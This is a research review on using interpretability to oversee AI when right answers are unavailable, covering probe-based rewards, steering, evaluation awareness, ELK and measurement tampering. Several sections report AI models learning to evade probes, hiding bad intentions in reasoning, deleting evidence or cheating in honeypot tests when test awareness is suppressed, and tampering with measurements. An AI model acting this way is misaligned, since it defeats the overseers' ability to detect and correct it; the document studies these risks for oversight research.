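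The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first six tokens of a reply. It compared the activations with and without steering, mainly by measuring how closely the change still followed the intended direction. On new concepts, its macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the three outcomes, was about 0.7 out of 1. It was best at recognising excessive steering, identifying 87% to 93% of those cases. Using the classifier to choose which strengths to try found about 98% of the successes found by trying every strength, while generating about 11% as much text.

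Fan and colleagues' classifier could save an overseer a lot of work, and the overseer can use it without knowing the right answer to the case. But it predicts only whether the concept will appear in a coherent reply. A triage model steered towards urgency might fluently tell a healthy patient to call an ambulance, and the classifier's prediction of success would be correct even though the advice was wrong.

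### When the right answer is within reach

The medical study doesn't show whether Qwen could have given the right answer. Sadeghi and Becker checked this more directly with three other models. They asked the models 4,000 factual questions, allowed them to reply "I don't know", and collected one main answer and five alternatives for each question. If the main answer was wrong but an alternative was right, the model could produce the correct answer.

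They then steered the models towards "unknown". Only 11%, 3% and 3% of the errors with a reachable answer became correct in the three models. Random directions did about as well, at 6%, 6% and 9%. This is weak evidence about truthfulness steering, because each model had only 33 to 71 of these errors and the steering wasn't designed to produce right answers. But it does show that steering can fix a few errors just by nudging a model between nearly tied answers.

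Steering did work as designed. It turned 18% to 44% of the wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently into "I don't know", but changed only 2% to 5% of those it gave consistently. Only 1% to 7% of correct answers also became abstentions. In Gemma, about 70 wrong answers became abstentions, compared with 5 correct ones.

That helps an overseer who doesn't know the answers, because they can pass the withdrawn questions to somebody else. But it has almost no effect on the confident errors, which are the errors an overseer is most likely to believe. The researchers also needed right answers to other questions to find the direction.

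Two other studies confirm that steering can control whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B declined to answer 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), steering raised abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400. Those totals don't show how many of the answers prevented by steering would have been wrong.

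One way to limit the damage is to steer only when the activations suggest a problem. Steering every case may make a model refuse questions it could have answered, so *Dr. No* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, adjusts the steering strength according to how active the model's abstention features are. Sadeghi and Becker tried a similar rule using a probe. In all three models, it withdrew more of the uncertain errors than weaker steering of every question that lost the same share of correct answers. But a rule that used only the model's uncertainty about its first word, without a probe, worked about as well overall.

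The best evidence that an intervention can bring out an answer the model holds internally comes from models that researchers told to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used questions that Llama-3.1-8B nearly always answered correctly when asked normally and wrongly when told to lie. The researchers looked for the attention heads whose removal most reduced the lying. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the model's ordinary error rate. With 20 heads removed, the model also described Jeff Bezos truthfully when asked to make up an account of him.

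In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the model demonstrably had the answer, and it withheld that answer because of a known instruction to lie. Neither condition was established for the hazards that Qwen missed. Huan and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose which heads to remove, and deleting the instruction would have been easier. The method would be more valuable for a model that lied without being told to, but an overseer would first have to find out that it was lying, and would still need some questions with known answers to choose the heads.

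## Can internal readings replace answers as a training signal?

Internal readings can help developers get more out of a limited supply of right answers, but the experiments so far don't show that they can replace answers nobody has. A reading can guide steering, and it can also serve as a reward during training, so that the model learns to write text that scores well on that reading. Bhalla and colleagues did this by subtracting unwanted concepts from a reward. A more ambitious use is to reward a model for being right, using a probe's output to determine which answers count as correct.

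### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The interpretability company Goodfire developed a method of this kind, called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied RLFR to hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model, on about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law and medicine.

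The method uses four probes, which are small attention networks instead of the linear probes in most earlier sections:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and the first probe marks the passages that make checkable claims (AUROC 0.88).
2. The second probe reads the activations for each claim and estimates the probability that it is false (AUROC 0.94). The system flags claims that score at least 0.7.
3. A separate prompt tells Gemma that a grader has questioned the claim. Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a sentence or two to add to the answer. For example, after writing that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, it corrected the number to seven.
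4. The third probe scores corrections and the fourth scores retractions (AUROC 0.88 for each). Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

A response earned the probe's score only if the original Gemma also judged it readable and specific. Leaving aside some upper and lower limits, the rewards were

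correction: P(fixed)

retraction: 0.65 · (P(retracted) − λ)

P is the probability that the relevant probe assigns to the response being successful. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers gave retractions a smaller reward. They also raised λ when more than 40% of responses were retractions and lowered it when fewer were.

The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions, applies only while the probes are running and adding Gemma's corrections to its answers. The table shows the effects of the training and the probes separately.

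| Setup | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes | 31% |
| Trained model with probes | 57% |
| Trained model with probes, best of 32 responses to each flagged claim | 58% |

Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model's own answers, which contained about as many claims as before but fewer false ones. Another 35 came indirectly from the corrections. Once Gemma's answer contained one, the rest of the answer had fewer errors, perhaps because Gemma became more cautious or no longer built on the first mistake. The corrections and retractions themselves contributed only 13.

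The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Gemma corrected 22% of those, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly. Most of the successes were retractions, which warn the reader about a claim but don't supply the right answer.

Training also made Gemma too willing to abandon true claims. Before training, it maintained about 37% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Afterwards it maintained almost none, probably because maintaining a claim never earned a reward. With the best of 32 responses, Gemma fixed or retracted about 3.1 false claims per answer and wrongly changed or withdrew 0.9 true ones, a score of +2.2 by the tally from the first section.

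A bad correction disrupted the rest of the text in about 3% of answers. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real legal case, Gemma wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept describing it and retracting what it had just written.

### Where the right answers entered

The probes learned what counts as true from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model that could search the web. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice. It labeled 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported. It then graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract the unsupported claims. These grades were the training data for the two reward probes.

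So RLFR didn't do without ground truth. It spread the answers Gemini had already found over new cases.

The benefit is mainly lower cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to score the first 300 steps of training would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times the $3,818 of computing time for the probes. That comparison leaves out the 660,000 Gemini grades used to train the probes, which would have cost about $23,000 at the same price per search. Including them reduces the saving to about 13-fold, but the overseer pays for them only once, so the saving grows as training continues.

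The contribution of the activations themselves is less clear. The researchers had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then selected among them using either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings. Selecting with the probes successfully handled 34% of the false claims that the system had caught, compared with 22% for the ratings. Gemma's activations therefore contained information that its ratings didn't reflect. But only the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, so the comparison doesn't hold the overseer's knowledge fixed.

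A fairer comparison would be with a language model fine-tuned on the same grades to score the text directly. LoRA fine-tuning beat probes in Mukherjee and Sitaram's comparison. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to write better corrections, and its success rate rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points. They abandoned that trial early in the project, so it is weak evidence against fine-tuning, and it didn't test a fine-tuned scorer.

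### Expensive answers and unavailable answers

Goodfire's post *Features as Rewards*, which has the same title as the paper, presents RLFR as a method for tasks where checking the truth is "either too expensive or infeasible". These are very different problems. An overseer can buy enough expensive answers to train a probe, then buy a few more to check whether the probe still works. If nobody has the answers, the overseer can do neither, and would have to fall back on easy-to-hard generalisation or unsupervised truth methods, with the problems described earlier.

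The experiment tested only questions whose answers could be found, though finding them takes substantial resources. Gemini could look up the facts for both the training and test questions, which covered the same subjects. The labels also came from a stronger model than the one being trained, whereas in scalable oversight the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees.

Gemini couldn't settle about 12% of the claims, either because it lacked enough information or because its two checks gave different verdicts. These claims resembled the harder problem, but the 58% figure counts only claims that Gemini judged false, so it doesn't show whether Gemma became more or less reliable on them.

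Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same instructions as before. If it consistently mistook some true claims for false ones, the probes could learn the mistake, Gemma could learn to "correct" those claims, and Gemini would count the corrections as successes. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which was possible because a person could verify the claims with a search engine.

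A probe can also only detect what the model represents. Goodfire suggests that Gemma's activations may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answers, for example because earlier training rewarded fluent and confident replies. If the probes mostly detect this uncertainty, they should work best on facts that Gemma has partly learned. They would be less useful on questions that nobody has answered, where a model may be wrong without any sign of uncertainty in its activations.

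Prasad and colleagues suggest sending a case to a more expensive checker whenever the probe is uncertain, which is sensible when such a checker exists. A better test of how probes perform when answers are unavailable would train them only on claims that are easy to check, then use extensive research to score them on claims that are hard to check. Even that test would cover only claims the researchers could verify.

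### A reward that rose without helping

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) shows that a system can score higher on an internal reading without doing its job any better. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. The study used Octo-Base, a model that controls robots, in a simulator called SimplerEnv. Robots often receive feedback on success only at the end of a task, so an internal signal that rated every movement would be valuable.

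SAE features looked promising as a training signal. They varied with the task and with the stage the robot had reached, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then generated several candidate movement sequences and had the robot carry out the one that scored highest on these features. This involved no training. The chosen sequences scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

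| How the robot chose its movements | Successes |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal method | 4 of 4 |
| The researchers' own sampling method | 3 of 4 |
| Highest SAE reward | 1 of 4 |
| Random sequences | 1 of 4 |
| Highest score on random features | 1 of 4 |

Four attempts per method are far too few to show that the SAE reward did harm, and Octo's normal method left no room for improvement. The result is still a useful warning, because the features had passed several tests that researchers might take as a reason to use them as a reward.

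Choosing among candidates did work for Gemma. One likely reason is that Gemini had graded hundreds of thousands of attempts by whether they fixed the error, so the probes learned to predict success itself. The robot's features were only loosely associated with success. An overseer without answers would be more like the robot researchers, but without a success rate to reveal the problem.

### Will the model learn to fool the reading?

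The robot couldn't learn to exploit its reward because its model never changed, but training adds that risk. Suppose a probe detects lies, and training penalises a model whenever the probe fires. The model can stop the probe from firing, and so avoid the penalty, either by lying less or by lying in ways the probe misses.

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known warnings against training a model on readings of its internals. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called such training "the most forbidden technique", because it ruins the tools people need to notice misbehaviour. Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but thinks other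 designs deserve study.

Goodfire's main reply is that its probes read a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. Otherwise, the model could get more reward by shifting its activations while writing the same false sentence. Because the frozen copy doesn't change, the same text always gets the same score, so the model has to write something different to get more reward. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, concedes that simple versions of training against a probe fail, but reports that this one kept working over billions of tokens.

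Freezing the reader doesn't stop a model from learning to write false text that the reader scores highly. Byrnes similarly argues that if a model happens to deceive in a way its detector misses, the reward will teach it to do so more often, even when training never changes what the detector reads. One of Gemma's failed corrections received a reward of 0.785 out of 1, so the risk isn't purely theoretical.

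Even so, the evidence suggests that Gemma mostly learned the intended behaviour. By Gemini's grading, and without choosing among several responses, the share of caught errors that Gemma fixed or retracted rose from 17% before training to 52% afterwards. If Gemma had only learned to fool the probes, that share should have stayed low. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, with a success rate of about 55% on each. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that evasion might still appear with more training.

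That reassurance depends on Gemini's answers, though. An overseer without such answers would see the rewards rise but wouldn't know whether the model had become more truthful or just better at getting high scores from the probes.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) that the dangers of training on internal readings are an open empirical question. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to rule out internal readings when outputs are allowed. Nanda worries less about training against a frozen probe, because researchers could probably train a new one afterwards, than about retraining the probe regularly as the model changes, which might produce a model that no probe can read.

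Nanda also thinks a reading may stay reliable during training if behaving well is easier than evading the reading, because training tends to find the easiest solution. This fits the results for Gemma, but an overseer can't assume that behaving well is easier for a model that gains a lot from deception.

Someone replying to Nanda's post argues that the overseer needs a detector that is not used in training. An overseer who trains only on a model's behaviour can still look for hidden problems in its written reasoning and activations. If the overseer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to hide the signs there too. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many tools, and one may keep working after another fails.

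McGrath similarly proposes using faster tools during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. As McGrath notes, many of these tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that evades one might evade several. Critics in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) doubt that any selective method can escape the problem, because the training pressure will move to parts of the model that nobody understands. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would permit training on readings under strict conditions, such as requiring developers to run their safety evaluations on an older version of the model that had not received this training.

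Much of the evidence about evasion comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer, which is easier to study than activations. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning could teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving. Activations may behave differently, but the result shows that evasion is a realistic worry.

Weaker pressure is harder to assess. OpenAI later examined what happened when some of its graders accidentally saw models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that the evidence rules out a huge, obvious effect, but not one too small for OpenAI's methods to detect and still large enough to make the reasoning a much less reliable guide to misbehaviour.

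Developers may also break their own rules by mistake. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for accidentally training against the chain of thought more than once. A plan that reserves some readings for testing would need better safeguards against such mistakes. Those safeguards would matter most to an overseer who doesn't know the right answers and has few other ways to find out that a reward is faulty.

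## Can an intervention tell the overseer something new?

An overseer can learn something new about how a model behaves by intervening on it, but the intervention alone can't show that the model's answers are right. The steering, editing and training in earlier sections mostly aimed to improve those answers, but an overseer can also change something inside a model just to see what happens. The result can be useful even if nobody would want to use the altered model.

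A model might behave well only because it recognises that its developers are testing it. Developers can suppress this recognition and see whether the model behaves worse. This could tell them something they can't look up and might not learn by asking the model.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's safety report, describes an experiment of this kind using 100 honeypot scenarios, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing a company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to find the evidence. A maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record.

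Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned (harmful or dishonest) action in any of the 100 scenarios. But in over 80% of them it also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved differently if it had believed the scenario was real. Anthropic's researchers investigated this in four steps:

1. They chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real".
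2. They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get a visible effect without garbling the text, and discarded any replies that a classifier judged to be nonsense.
3. They counted how often the model mentioned a test and how often it misbehaved.
4. As a control, they did the same with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features.

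| Model | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, one test-awareness direction suppressed | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Sonnet 4.5, one random feature suppressed | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, unaltered | About 11% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. The random features had a smaller effect.

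The results varied between tests. In 50 scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research, the unaltered Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test and never misbehaved. Suppression led to misconduct in at most a few of these scenarios, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the 50. In a test about financial crimes, where Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10% of the time, suppression caused no misconduct.

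A version of Sonnet 4.5 saved partway through training was more sensitive. Suppressing some directions made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 did in the honeypots. Anthropic concluded that the finished model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that training had also improved its behaviour in other ways.

### What else the steering might have changed

The researchers could interpret this result without a right answer by comparing each altered model with the unaltered one. They only had to recognise that deleting evidence is wrong, not know in advance what Sonnet 4.5 would do if it stopped suspecting a test.

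The harder problem is working out what caused the change:

observed change = effect of less test awareness + effect of everything else the steering altered

Steering may worsen a model's reasoning. When the researchers suppressed one direction in the file-deletion scenario, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually reason about it first. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have just taken every available action, or that the steering had somewhat damaged its reasoning.

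The directions might also represent more than test awareness. If one partly represented ethical caution, suppressing it would cause misconduct whether or not the model suspected a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompts and feature labels don't mention good or bad behaviour. But a feature for "fake or suspicious content" could plausibly help a model notice suspicious requests as well as staged ones. In longer conversations led by an AI auditor, suppressing this feature made several kinds of bad behaviour more common. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own, which is also how a less suspicious model might behave.

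The random control helps rule out general disturbance as the cause of the misconduct. A rise to 1% or 2% means only one or two scenarios, but 8% or 9% is hard to dismiss when ten random features produced no misconduct in about 1,000 runs. However, the researchers matched the random features only to the other SAE features. The four directions made from pairs of prompts varied in length, and one of those directions caused the file deletion.

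Steering directions of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Matching them by their effect on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would show whether equally disruptive steering also leads to misconduct.

Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. The researchers collected ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. This is weak support, but it can't be a side effect of steering.

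An experiment that finds no change is also hard to interpret. The financial-crimes result could mean that the model's good behaviour didn't depend on recognising tests, or that the researchers suppressed the wrong directions. Researchers could check whether suppression works by trying it on models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations, which would allow this check.

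A rise in misconduct also does not prove that the model was faking its good behaviour. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles.

### Newer models and simpler experiments

Anthropic has continued to study test awareness in its 2026 models. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the card also covered suppressing internal test awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Anthropic also found significant test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words, so counting how often a model mentions a test would miss some of it.

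For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

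The post's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, at least for the 43% figure. A reading can link a choice to test awareness without showing whether the model would have made a better, worse or similar choice if it had been unaware. Suppressing the awareness and rerunning the scenario tests this more directly.

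Overseers can also run a similar experiment without access to the model's activations, by telling the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, but the experiment took only a few days.

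*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed it in opposite directions.

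If a model's belief about the purpose of a test is what matters, experiments that suppress a general sense of being tested could miss the effect. It is easy to tell a model in a prompt that it is being tested, but a model that already suspects a test may not believe a prompt that says the situation is real. Steering is probably most useful for those models.

### Eight practitioners with a slider

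*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) studied how people reason when they can run such experiments themselves. The eight participants were machine-learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used activation steering before. In sessions of about 40 minutes, they investigated errors made by CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels.

The participants used a web tool that listed SAE features by their influence on the model's prediction, with example images and short descriptions. A slider changed a feature's activation a to

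a′ = a(1 + m)

where m ranged from −1, which removed the feature, to 1, which doubled it. The tool then showed the new prediction.

The participants investigated two faults, with two images for each. In the first pair, words printed on the image misled the model. In the second, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. The participants first studied each fault using only the list of features, then got the sliders.

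All eight corrected both faults, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Before they had the sliders, all of them reasoned from which features seemed to be associated with the prediction. With the sliders, all of them tested whether changing a feature changed the prediction, and six stated a hypothesis first. Six also said afterwards that they trusted the explanations because of how the model had responded.

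The participants reasoned differently once they could steer, but the study doesn't show that steering led them to better conclusions. They always used the sliders second, so practice could explain some of the change, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The faults were also easy to guess from the images, and one participant asked for a harder case that people couldn't work out by themselves.

The researchers checked the participants' corrections only against the correct labels. The participants could see these labels throughout, so their corrections were oracle interventions. One participant fixed the first fault in four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible. Without the label, that person could not have known when to stop.

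Nobody checked whether the corrections worked on other images, although several participants raised this concern. Suppressing a "woman" feature might correct the label for a female doctor whom the model had labeled a nurse, but it might also make the model label a female nurse a doctor. The experiment can show that the feature affects the prediction even if nobody knows the woman's job, but somebody has to find out her job to know whether the new prediction is better.

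### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Another way to learn from a model's internals is to extract an idea that people don't have and teach it to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human.

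AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred with the activations z⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for the simplest direction v that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at or near zero. The method takes AlphaZero's preference between the continuations as given and doesn't require a person to name the concept or label any positions.

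This produced many directions, most of which were useless or already familiar. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- **Difficulty:** they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability:** for each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of example positions. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
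- **Novelty:** they tried to reconstruct each direction from AlphaZero's activations on human games, and then from its activations on its own games. They kept a concept only if its own games always gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated another 27.1% of those remaining.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both of the last two filters. The novelty filter compares samples of games, so it only roughly measures what people know. A concept that grandmasters understand but rarely use could pass this filter.

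Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
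| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle from the first round, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance exposed the enemy king, which let White later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

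The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. Each change was a whole number of puzzles, so with that mix of gains and losses the standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three times its standard error, rather than about seven times. It is probably still more than chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with the reported standard error, and it comes from only four people.

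The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may have taught the players to look for surprising moves in general, though they think such experienced players would be less prone to this. The experiments with AI students were better controlled, and those students learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

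The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another.

The earlier version also describes an intervention on AlphaZero itself. When the researchers strengthened directions for known chess themes, such as using a vacant square, AlphaZero found more of the recommended moves in puzzles on those themes, which showed that the directions influenced its play. But the puzzles already had recommended solutions, so the researchers were testing the method on familiar ideas, not the new ones.

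The teaching study counted a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it. A higher score therefore shows that a grandmaster had become better at predicting AlphaZero. It doesn't directly show that the moves AlphaZero chose were best. AlphaZero's strength makes that likely, but a player who copied one of its mistakes would also have scored a point.

Strong players or other programs can check a chess idea by playing the position out many times, since the rules decide who wins. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are easier to verify there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A stricter version of their study could play out each puzzle from both AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's original choice, and count the lesson as correct only if AlphaZero's move got better results.

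## What follows for overseeing systems that outperform human experts?

Examining the internals of a system that outperforms human experts can give an overseer reasons to distrust its answer but can't by itself show that the answer is right. In chess, people can test AlphaZero's ideas by playing out the position. Many questions in medicine, science and security have no such test, so the overseer has to decide how far to trust an interpretation of the system's internals.

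### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known argument for doubting such readings. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. If a thief will tamper with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations to predict the image correctly. The overseer therefore adds a second part, the reporter, which reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

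People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. They hope to get a direct translator, which finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what is represented there. But they might get a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
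| Nobody touches the diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens, and the tape shows | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake image | Present | Gone | Present |

People can label the first three cases correctly, but the two reporters give the same answers on all of them, so more cases of the same kind wouldn't help, as with the chest-drain classifier. The reporters answer differently only on the perfect fake, which nobody watching the video can label.

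Mistakes in the labels make things worse. Suppose 1 in 100 training cases contains a perfect fake that people have labelled "present". The human simulator matches all 100 labels and the direct translator matches 99, so training would favour the human simulator.

The same problem affects any probe trained on questions people can check. So far, probes trained on easy questions have mostly recovered the truth in the quirky models, but several methods meant to detect truth have instead followed a character's opinion or a statement's political leaning.

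### Making the human simulator harder to learn

A training penalty on how the reporter works might separate the two reporters if labels can't. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties and, for each one, looked for a plausible situation in which it would fail.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It only has to locate human concepts, while the human simulator has to reproduce human reasoning | Locating the concepts gets harder as the predictor grows, but human reasoning stays the same size |
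| Computing time | It can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached | If the training questions need little reasoning, simulating a person may be quicker |
| Reliance on the predicted video | It needs facts about the diamond, not the picture | A reporter may detect that a person will believe the fake before the predictor has produced the picture |
| Inconsistency between cases | The human simulator would report a theft when the tampering shows, but not in a nearly identical theft where it doesn't | A reporter could learn to tell false stories that fit together |

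The failure of the complexity penalty is the most worrying here because it would appear as systems became more capable than people. The penalty might work on every model small enough for researchers to check, then start to favour the human simulator in larger models.

The researchers were more hopeful about computing time and consistency, especially together. A reporter that has to keep its false answers consistent across many cases may need more computation than one that reports the facts. They could imagine ways for a reporter to look consistent using little computation, but thought this objection was far from conclusive.

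The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can defeat this too, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would believe.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the model, which is a much higher standard than engineers normally set. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

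### Moving the problem into the features

Marks expects that an overseer can't avoid this problem by looking at the features each reporter uses, even though that approach worked for SHIFT with gender and profession.

The direct translator might rely on a feature for "true" and the human simulator on a feature for "true according to smart humans". Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it, but these two features would be active on the same text for every statement that people can check. The overseer could not tell the features apart this way, so they still would not know which reporter they had.

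Marks suggests interpreting a feature by its connections to other features, not only by the text that activates it. For example, one reader of the proposal pointed out that a classifier might use a feature that represents how clever the questioner seems. Using this feature to choose the wording of an answer would be reasonable, but using it to choose the answer would be a warning sign, which an overseer could recognise without knowing the right answer. But a human simulator might simulate one fixed kind of person and need no such feature, so failing to find it would not be very reassuring.

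### Signs of tampering

Marks thinks the method has a better chance against measurement tampering, in which a system makes the measurements of its work look good without achieving the intended result. The overseer then only has to recognise a suspicious topic, such as cameras in Marks's vault example, which is much easier than telling two kinds of truth apart.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for this problem. In one, each example is a short computer program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. Some programs replace the diamond with a hard rock and alter the vault so that it still reports a diamond's shine and description.

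The data have a trusted part, where the actions are simple enough that the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where all three measurements are sometimes positive even though the diamond is gone. The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to tell these fake successes from real ones without using any true labels from the untrusted part.

One method uses failed tampering to look for successful tampering. For example, if measurements meant to check that a diamond is in a vault show something shiny enough but not hard enough, the overseer can tell that something odd has happened without knowing where the diamond is. The researchers trained a probe to separate untrusted cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases, where the measurements always agree. They then applied the probe to untrusted cases where every measurement was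 positive, hoping that successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model.

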